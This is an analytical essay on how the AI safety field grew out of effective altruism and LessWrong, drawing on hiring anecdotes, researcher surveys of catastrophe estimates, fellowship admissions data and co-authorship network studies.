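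Close ties also affect hiring, even when nobody intends them to. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that he had to investigate strangers from scratch, while "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Suppose an employer receives 100 applications, ten of them from acquaintances, and has time to investigate only ten of the strangers. Acquaintances then make up half of the serious candidates, although they sent a tenth of the applications. If most of the people the employer knows are effective altruists, this favours effective altruists even if the employer has no preference for them.

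Researchers gave Transformer several reasons for publishing on forums or personal sites before, or instead of, going through peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to overtake people within two years may feel there is no time to write papers at all. The founding culture's belief in an approaching catastrophe supports its habit of publishing on forums by making slow publication seem irresponsible. That habit should weaken if people come to expect more time.

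Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some hand the job to a chatbot. Machine-learning researchers with no ties to LessWrong also post their papers online before a journal or conference has accepted them, so the preference for speed is poor evidence of the founders' influence. Its usefulness explains it well enough. Posting on LessWrong is better evidence, because outsiders seldom do it.

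David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't submit to the usual machine-learning conferences. In 2023 he listed three common answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these answers was that forums check research better. The second answer fits a field whose founders taught themselves and then trained others.

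LessWrong's more selective sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, turns the habit into a rule. To become a member, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. The rule still has less force than the principles of bioethics, because an alignment researcher can have a good career without joining the forum.

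Insularity harms the research itself. Specialists in language technology complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, kept rediscovering existing methods because they ignored the established conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the subject's popularity is misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Interpretability was not among the founders' main research agendas. So the network can keep directing people towards a few subjects even when those subjects change, and a researcher who looked for the founders' influence only in their original topics would miss that this pattern had lasted.

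### Changes of name

In March 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, about effective altruism. She said she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the term and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". She later told Time that she saw her position as more like that of people who overlap with a political ideology without having an affiliation.

The second answer fits the public record better. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with safety strategy (Fortune, 2025). Readers of the EA Forum mostly put the Wired remarks down to public relations. Bankman-Fried had been the best-known effective altruist in business and an early investor in Anthropic, and his fraud conviction made the name a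 liability. An Anthropic employee who calls himself an effective altruist took a milder view in the same discussion, saying that the quotations were misleading on their own. He described the company as much closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, but much further from it than the movement's own organisations.

Amodei changed how she described herself within a short time, but nothing suggests that her values changed. How people label themselves depends on who is asking and what has been in the news, which is a problem for any survey that asks whether respondents are effective altruists.

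Charitable giving is harder to explain as a matter of wording. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined stock at about $99 billion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also promised 5% of its shares and that non-profits are already preparing to expand. Although the founders avoid the movement's name, as a group they may become one of the largest donors to its causes.

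The pledge is still only moderate evidence that the founders of Anthropic have kept the movement's ethics. According to a company filing, it is voluntary and revocable. If the seven founders honour it, they will have almost $20 billion left, or nearly $3 billion each, so they won't have to live anything like as frugally as Toby Ord. Very rich people with no ties to effective altruism also promise to give away most of their fortunes. Who receives the money will be better evidence than the percentage pledged. Donations for malaria nets, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction would reflect the movement's priorities in a way that a new wing for a university hospital would not.

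In other cases, the language of AI safety has outlasted its founding concerns. A writer on the EA Forum described meeting several people who had finished an introductory AI safety course by BlueDot, a training organisation, and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. These are one person's anecdotes, and the writer was arguing that the field had drifted from its purpose. But any head count of AI safety would include such graduates as new members, while a count of self-described effective altruists would leave out the Anthropic founders.

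The same ambiguity applies to universities. MacAskill reported in October 2025, without giving figures, that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses. This could mean that the same organisers run the same discussions under a name that puts off fewer students, much as Open Philanthropy kept its relationship with the movement when it became Coefficient Giving. It could also mean that students now start with a paper on language models and never hear about Singer's drowning child. Comparing the groups' reading lists and organisers before and after the change would show which is happening. If it is the second, the movement is losing a recruitment channel as well as a name, and the effect on the wider field will take several years to appear.

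### Regret and relief

Matt Reardon, who has advised people at the careers service 80,000 Hours, is among those who regret the separation. He describes a deliberate change from an effective altruism "community" to an AI safety "field". Organisations that needed lawyers, accountants and engineers stopped expecting newcomers to make moral commitments such as giving away their income or avoiding animal products. They also stopped expecting them to care about unusual decision theories, the one line of early technical work that had lasted, according to the EA Forum retrospective.

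Reardon calls this a worthwhile experiment, but he complains that the collapse of FTX turned it into "the only lifeboat in a storm", so that hardly anyone was left to argue about what a better world would look like. He also says that professionalisation and the growing focus on AI had both begun before the collapse. If he is right, 2022 seems to have sped up existing changes more than it opened a new sensitive period. He has an interest in the matter, since he was recruiting a co-founder for a project to revive local effective altruism groups.

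The web programme director at 80,000 Hours argued for keeping the connection with effective altruism because nobody yet knows which interventions will make advanced AI go well, so people in the field need to be able to reconsider their plans from first principles. They may also face moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights. In the director's view, effective altruism trains people to discuss these questions openly, while people in a professional field tend to play down moral argument to seem normal.

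Others see the separation as healthy. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* expresses a tentative hope that AI safety would grow among machine-learning researchers while effective altruism grew in other causes. A commenter compared effective altruism to a university, which doesn't fail when its students graduate and leave. Global health existed long before the movement, and people can work in it without attending the movement's meetings. On this view, AI safety was unusual only because it grew up inside the movement, and it should become as independent as global health.

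Separation could also help recruitment. Another commenter met someone at a 2023 effective altruism conference in London who hadn't known the event covered AI safety until a friend suggested going. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related political argument that a technical community worried about extinction raised the alarm before it had built a coalition that ordinary people would want to join.

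Some effective altruists want separation for the opposite reason, to protect their own movement. People who worked on global health said that conferences full of AI researchers no longer felt meant for them. One of Reardon's readers asked why anyone working on other problems should stay if the movement now considers it settled how to do the most good. If such people leave, the remaining members will care more about AI on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. The same thing happens in Harrison and Carroll's simulation when misfits leave. One commenter instead wanted effective altruism and AI safety to overlap more, because researchers who align AI with human interests rarely consider the interests of other animals.

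This disagreement is partly about facts. MacAskill believes that people from effective altruism tend to achieve much more in AI safety than others do, and he quotes a list of a dozen or so prominent researchers with some connection to the movement. A grant-maker at Open Philanthropy also thought that effective altruists were still doing better, person for person. But for years the movement was one of very few routes into the field. People who entered in 2014 have had a decade to become prominent, and nearly all of them came through those few routes. A fairer test would take people who started in the same year, with and without ties to effective altruism, and compare them five or ten years later.

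Almost all of these arguments took place on the EA Forum, among people who still care enough about effective altruism to write there. A chip engineer who joined an AI safety team last year for the interesting work has no reason to post about AI safety's separation from it, and may not know the two were ever connected.

### Assessors inside the companies

A change in autumn 2026 may have opened a new sensitive period. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but both companies can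 remove some material, and OpenAI can also ask for delays.

METR could influence the AI companies, or they could influence it. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder with ties to effective altruism. So the founders' network supplied many of the people who now have desks or similar access inside the companies. Anthropic's leaders come from the same network, so this arrangement changes less there than the formal agreement implies.

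The companies might equally change the assessors. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that many policy, legal and communications staff used to review researchers' drafts, mainly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Embedded assessors are more independent than employees, but they may learn which findings lead to long negotiations over redactions and gradually stop looking for them. Fast and open posting is therefore the founding trait most at risk. A researcher could watch for this by comparing how quickly and bluntly METR publishes before and after the agreements, and by comparing METR with assessors who stayed outside the companies.

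Two months is far too short to tell, because an imprint would show only after the agreements had ended or the first assessors had moved on. The best place to look may be the job itself, since the first holders of new posts in Silicon Valley start-ups had a lasting influence on what colleagues expected. If the first embedded assessors state explicit probabilities of disaster and argue in long memos, their colleagues may come to think of that as the job. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners suggests a different kind of successor, since an experienced auditor could do much of this work without having read LessWrong.

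## Surveys and admissions data on people in AI safety

The most detailed count of people working in AI safety, from September 2025, gives an estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's estimate three years earlier was 400.

### Growth since the founding

The author listed 70 technical organisations and 45 others, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety. On these figures, the technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%, both close to the 25% in the simple model of a growing field.

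Those rates are probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. The calculation includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example, the year it opened. Someone who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research anywhere, while the calculation gives about 50. Going from 400 people to 1,100 in three years means growth of 40% a year, but that is probably too high, since the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

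Allowing for all these errors, at least nine in ten people in AI safety joined after the founding period, which ended around 2016. Even if 100 people already worked in the field then and all of them stayed, they would make up only 9% of the 2025 workforce. So if a founding trait is common today, most of the people who have it must have joined later.

The count also depends on how AI safety is defined. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley said that it had about 18 people doing technical work, not the ten on the list, and that the list left out Chinese institutes and academics who don't use the label. A member of a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought that only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

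Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a newer estimate that covers only the AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with 25 in the 2025 count. Six months of hiring can hardly explain a gap that large, so Olson was probably using a broader meaning of safety, and Mentat complains that the figure comes without a definition. The narrow count is closer to the community that grew out of the founding, but a researcher studying how far the founders' culture reaches would need the broad one.

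The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 34 at machine-learning and AI ethics venues in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Many of their authors presumably work outside the listed organisations, though someone who spends two months a year on safety can also write a paper without being included in a count of full-time staff.

An April 2026 review of hiring expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. Many of them won't find jobs, partly because the field is short of senior researchers to supervise them. That shortage would also weaken the socialisation of newcomers into the field's culture.

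### The AE Studio surveys of 2024

In April 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results for the researchers. The two groups differed more than one might expect of a movement and its offshoot.

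| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men for each woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Age | Mostly under 30 | Mostly over 30 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Involved for at least two years | About 40% | About 65% |

The gender gap seems to be inherited more from engineering and computer science than from effective altruism, but the evidence comes from few people. If 84% of the researchers were men, as Berg and colleagues report, and men outnumbered women nine to one, the sample included about a dozen women, too few to show whether newer recruits differ from older ones.

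On moral questions, the researchers valued compassion highly and tradition little, and they varied widely in how much they valued liberty. This fits the founders' concern for distant strangers, but it is also what one would expect of young, mostly left-leaning graduates. A general measure of compassion also doesn't show whether someone feels a duty to people who will live in a thousand years.

The researchers also scored above the general population on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. If so, the field selects for personality as well as beliefs. But regularly reading about human extinction could also make people more anxious.

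The clearest sign of change is in research agendas. The researchers AE Studio surveyed thought most highly of interpretability and of evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, the category closest to MIRI's early research. AE Studio had recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, where one would expect the founders' agenda to have the strongest support. If it had lost support even there, it had probably lost at least as much elsewhere.

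Both groups misjudged their own colleagues. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, within five years, but they thought most other alignment researchers did. The effective altruists expected their community to rate work on AI risk at 4.43 out of 5, but the average was 3.84. They considered global health and animal welfare more promising. The AGI forecasts are now out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to be careful with interviews. A member who describes what "the community" believes may make its views sound more uniform, and closer to those of its leaders and funders, than they are.

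Some readers doubted that the respondents represented the field. One, who had started the alignment survey and given up, expected busy senior researchers to skip it and junior people on the edge of the field to fill it in. AE Studio replied that about three-quarters of the alignment researchers who responded had done alignment work for more than a year, about 80% had funding, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Eighteen percent also said they led or helped to lead an organisation.

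That answers part of the complaint, but recruiting on LessWrong is a bigger problem for studying founding culture. People who never visit the site had almost no chance to take part, so the survey can't show what share of the field still has ties to LessWrong. The companion survey has the opposite gap, because AE Studio excluded effective altruists who also did technical alignment work.

In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists who had been in the movement for years did not rate work on AI risk significantly higher than recent arrivals did. This seems to count against socialisation, since veterans should have been more worried if members gradually persuaded one another to worry about AI. But the test is unreliable because veterans who became convinced may have taken jobs in alignment research, in which case AE Studio would have left them out.

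### Estimates of catastrophe inside and outside the field

Of AI safety's founding traits, the belief that AI could end human life is the most surveyed. In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit on existential security asked the leaders attending it how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. None of them said less than 5%, and nine said 70% or more.

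Grace, Stewart and colleagues had asked AI researchers a similar question in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Half of those who answered said 5% or less. The most optimistic of the 59 leaders was therefore about as worried as the typical AI researcher.

The two questions differed, however. The leaders' question covered catastrophes from any cause, including nuclear war, but only until 2100. Grace's team asked about disasters caused by AI and set no deadline. They also asked more than two years earlier, and AI improved a great deal in between. The wording of other surveys differs even more.

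| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 1,321 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience of a public event at Harvard | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
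| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| 111 AI experts surveyed by Field | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

The Harvard audience shows how much self-selection can affect risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's estimates from before the event began. These were higher than the leaders' estimates, though many in the audience had probably done nothing more than come to hear about the subject.

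Selection could also produce most of the gap between the leaders and ordinary AI researchers. The researchers' mean was more than three times their median, so a minority of them must have given very high estimates. A group recruited only from that minority would look as worried as the leaders, even if nobody in it had persuaded anyone else.

Risk estimates also differ between organisations. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of 44 people, MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than other respondents. This is consistent with founder imprinting being strongest at the field's oldest organisation, but equally consistent with selection, because someone who puts the danger at 5% has little reason to apply to MIRI.

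The best test of whether the belief has spread on its merits is whether researchers with no ties to the founders hold it. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, says in its *FAQ* that it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, described the survey's topic only as the future of AI progress, and got answers from 15%. Just over 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was still 5%.

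So people can take the founders' central worry somewhat seriously without belonging to their community. I would not rely on the number itself, because someone who has hardly thought about a question may say 5% to mean "unlikely".

By autumn 2023, many well-known AI scientists had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so their colleagues could have picked up the worry from them.

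In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for such probabilities at all. They think the question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In summer 2024 they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

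This is consistent with the 5% median, since a person can think AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fake news this year. But it does distinguish AI researchers from the founders, who reasoned by expected value and would have put extinction first at those odds. The belief that AI could end humanity seems to have spread more widely than the expected-value reasoning that made it a priority.

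Each team has reason to doubt the other's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4%. The published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with other AI experts directly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated these statements:

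| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The differences are large, but the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was based. About 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted replied.

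His questions about vocabulary are more informative, because they rely on the whole sample. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. It was central to the founders' case, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's early proposal for what a superintelligent system should aim at. Most experts still agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so they had evidently reached a mild version of the founders' conclusion without learning their arguments.

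Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms, and he recommends explaining the concepts better. That may work, but it is just as likely that people learn the terms because they are already concerned.

The leaders surveyed in 2026 still held the belief, but its content may be shifting. 43 of the 59 wanted the community to direct more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the founders' original fear, that a misaligned AI would take over by itself, although those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted to spend more on it. One participant pointed out that the organisers had circulated widely read memos arguing for attention to human takeovers, and had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas. Leaders may also have thought that misaligned AI already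 got most of the money, and wanted a different balance without being any less worried about it.

### How people get in

Fellowships now choose many of the field's newcomers, so their admissions rules help determine which traits those newcomers bring. MATS (2026) analysed its selection for summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. A language model helped screen applicants and then scored the remaining applications. In the experimental research track, the roughly 600 people with the best scores then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

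The score for that track gives 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills such as communication. Mathematics makes up a fifth of technical ability, or 7% of the total, which is less than half the weight of machine-learning engineering. MIRI's early research would have required something close to the reverse balance between those two. The formula gives no credit for a giving pledge or a concern for future generations.

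MATS's scoring favours applicants who have already worked on problems similar to the work on offer, whatever their ethics. It multiplies the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's background is distant from that work. A physicist with 8 out of 10 for research would be treated as having 4.8, which would take 1.6 points off her total.

The founders' networks can still matter in other parts of the process. References from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly associated with selection, but they were only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Most of that second association disappeared once MATS accounted for other information. A coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but not how well fellows did afterwards.

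Neither result proves that the criterion is useless, because mentors rate only the people who get in. The 1964 study of programmers' aptitude tests had the same limitation. Even so, MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, and making references from AI safety organisations more visible to reviewers, which would help applicants who already know someone in the field. It also recommends continuing to score applicants' "theory of change", their account of how their work would lead to a safer outcome, which favours people familiar with the field's arguments.

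Selection seems stricter for some jobs than others. According to the April 2026 review of hiring, organisations can recruit lawyers and finance staff from outside the community, but they want the people who run programmes and bring in new talent to know the field and share its mission. Experienced managers who meet both conditions are scarce. If this is right, the founding culture could remain strongest among the people who choose the next recruits, even as the rest of the workforce becomes more ordinary.

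Funders have asked people already in the field how they entered it. Asya, who works on training and recruitment grants at Coefficient Giving, describes surveys from 2020 and 2023 of people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. In the 2023 survey, 329 people listed the four things that had most influenced their careers.

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
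| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

The founding communities built most of these channels, and respondents named them without a prompt. But Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it chose whom to ask. An engineer whose manager moved her to a safety team was unlikely to be on its list. The "university groups" category also combines groups about effective altruism with groups only about AI safety.

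### Beliefs before and after joining

None of these sources shows, for each year, how many of the people joining AI safety had already been involved in effective altruism. Coefficient Giving surveyed people twice, but Asya gives percentages only for 2023. The published summary of MATS admissions doesn't separate effective altruists from other applicants. MATS also asked 123 former fellows how the programme had helped them, and they mentioned skills, a stronger CV, professional contacts and references. Their answers don't show whether the programme changed their beliefs.

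Without that information, the same survey result can have different causes. Suppose 60% of newcomers and 80% of veterans hold a founding belief. One possible cause is socialisation, where 20 of every 100 newcomers adopt the belief after joining. Another is selection, where nobody changes their mind, but of every 100 newcomers, 25 of the 40 who don't hold the belief eventually leave, so 60 of the remaining 75 hold it. A third is that 80% of the veterans already held the belief when they joined, because the field recruited differently then.

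Individual stories suggest that both processes occur. Asya describes the careers of eight people. Max, one of them, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming and had to go well, before he knew anyone worked on the problem. Catherine became interested through arguments with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, and Aric left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was important. Asya chose these people because she admired their work, so their stories can't show which process is more common.

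MATS could cheaply test whether its programme changes fellows' views by asking all its applicants what they believe, then asking again two years later. About 63 people were on its waiting list in 2026, and they probably resemble the fellows who only just got in. If those fellows moved further towards the founders' views than the people on the waiting list did, the programme probably changed their minds. The comparison would understate the effect if many people on the waiting list joined a similar fellowship instead.

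Even that would miss everyone who enters AI safety without a fellowship. AI Impacts already invites thousands of published AI researchers to its surveys and repeats most of the questions each time. If it also asked whether they work on AI safety, when they started and whether they had been involved in effective altruism by then, it would cover some of the people whom forum posts and funders' lists miss.

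## Publication records in AI safety

Papers leave a dated, public record of who worked with whom, on what subject and where they published. That record includes people who would never answer a survey about their ethics. But papers seldom reveal motives. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from explaining bomb-making looks much the same whether its author fears human extinction or works for a company that wants to avoid a scandal.

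### Who writes with whom

If a field recruits through its members' networks, its researchers should co-author papers mostly with one another. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this pattern in both AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four covered machine learning in general, five covered language technology, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems.

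They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept papers that contained at least one, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the fraction of its matched keywords that were safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as safety papers and the 2,959 that scored 0 as ethics papers, and the other 609 fell in between. Authors received scores from their papers in the same way, and the author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

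Homophily in this network was 83.1%, meaning that about five in six co-author links joined two people on the same side. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of the network, to one side or the other. They describe the links as joining people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but if that were strictly true, no link could cross the divide, because someone who has written only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers.

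The figure should also be compared with what chance would produce. The published percentages imply about 277 co-author links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to subject, about half of all links would still have joined two people in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, randomised versions of the network that show what chance alone would produce. One keeps every link and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but randomises who is linked to whom. They ran each model a thousand times, and the real network was significantly more homophilous than either.

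Neither null model corrects for a circularity in the labels, which arises because any paper two people write together counts towards both their scores. Suppose safety and ethics papers are equally common, everyone writes three papers, and each team forms at random. Two people who share a safety paper each have a 75% chance of writing at least one more, which would make them safety authors. About 63% of links would then join people on the same side, even though nobody prefers to work with their own side. Shuffling the labels gives 50%, so the real network would exceed that baseline even without such a preference. The divide is probably real, since 83% is well above 63%, but it is narrower than the comparison with chance suggests.

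The study's other well-known result is that connections between the two groups depend on very few people. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these connections. The detailed results are for authors rather than papers, and give the number of shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher that pass through the best-connected people.

| Share of these chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
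|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

When the labels were shuffled, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5% of authors. So most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect nearly everyone, rather than from the safety and ethics labels. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

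Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They argued that preprints might not represent the communities well and that many would be counted twice when they later appeared at a conference. They also left out journals and company reports, and their data start in 2020. These choices are reasonable for a study of conferences, but they exclude LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and everything MIRI and FHI wrote in their first fifteen years, so the network omits anyone who publishes only on the founders' own forums.

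Even a perfect measure of how rarely safety and ethics researchers write papers together wouldn't prove that safety researchers inherited their founders' culture. The two groups may work apart because they have different training, as heart surgeons and dermatologists do, and the founders of AI ethics may also have contributed to the separation. A more direct test would identify everyone who had coauthored papers with staff of MIRI, FHI or Russell's centre by 2016, then check whether people a few coauthorship links away from them still favour the founders' agendas more than other safety researchers do.

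### What the two literatures have in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, came closer to covering the founding community's work. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of the two main conferences since 2018, which gave 1,770 papers. Safety has no comparable conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and collected another 1,397, including preprints, from the websites of research groups and individuals, including MIRI, FHI, Russell's centre, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They still left out forum posts, which usually lack the standard author and date information that such a study needs.

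One of them read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies. Only ethics papers dealt much with harm to the climate, the use of algorithms to manage workers, or ways for people to challenge automated decisions. Self-improving AI systems and outsiders tampering with the reward signals a system learns from appeared almost only in safety papers. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system would affect in its design, which safety researchers almost never did.

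The AI ethics and AI safety literatures overlapped on how to interpret AI systems, whether benchmarks can be trusted, how to govern AI, and how to prevent malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often had different goals when they studied the same subject. Ethics researchers study explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers hope to prevent the failure.

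Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the two collections year by year. Safety papers became more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers showed no similar shift toward safety papers. This could mean that the founders' way of describing the subject is fading as the field grows. Writing style could also explain part of the shift, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which make their prose more alike.

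### What happened to the early research agendas

A 2026 genealogy of AI safety traces the field's research agendas. Its author collected 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and linked them to 129 people or organisations and 18 research directions. The author also counted preprints that mention each direction's keywords.

Foundations and strategy, the group that includes MIRI's mathematics and FHI's philosophy, made up 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. The first percentage is based on only nine events. The author also searched recent years more thoroughly, so the event counts partly reflect search effort. The histories of individual agendas are more informative.

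| Agenda | Origin | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad philosophy of global risks | FHI, 2005 | Shrank after the mid-2010s; FHI closed in 2024 |
| Agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents | MIRI, 2013 | Few events after 2021; MIRI turned to communications and policy in 2024 |
| Value learning | Russell's centre, 2016 | Few separate events after 2021; merged into other work |
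| Learning from human feedback | Industry researchers, 2016–2017 | Became standard practice; preprints rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Industry researchers, 2020 | Grew; preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 |
| Evaluations and AI control | New organisations, from 2021 | Grew, with much of the money for evaluations coming from governments |

AI control, in the last row, means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. The keyword counts are rough, especially for agent foundations, a term newer than much of the work it describes. But *Whose Safety?*, which used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers, supports the same conclusion. Of the 2,182 papers it classed as AI safety, 37 were about agent foundations and 761 were about interpretability. AE Studio's survey respondents, recruited on LessWrong,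 were also least enthusiastic about theory. Evidence for the decline comes from events, papers and opinions, which each have different gaps, so it is one of the better-supported findings about any founding trait.

In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Safety researchers developed the method partly to give future systems goals that are hard to write down. Companies now use it to make commercial chatbots helpful, an example of exaptation, in which something developed for one purpose is adopted for another. An engineer may use the method every day without any interest in its original purpose. Counting papers that use the method as safety research would make the field look far larger than the community that shares its concerns.

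Interpretability roughly kept pace with AI safety research as a whole. The genealogy's count of all safety preprints, which includes each paper only once, rose about elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while interpretability rose between nine- and tenfold.

Funding came before research in some areas and after it in others. Redwood Research received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and had a formal agenda for AI control by 2023, so the money came before most of the papers. Grants for governance research rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, also ahead of publications. In evaluations, research came before funding. Specialist organisations opened in 2022 and 2023, but the genealogy lists no separate grants for the subject until 2024. About $97 million followed in two years, mostly from public bodies, although some of that is money they had budgeted and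 announced but not yet spent.

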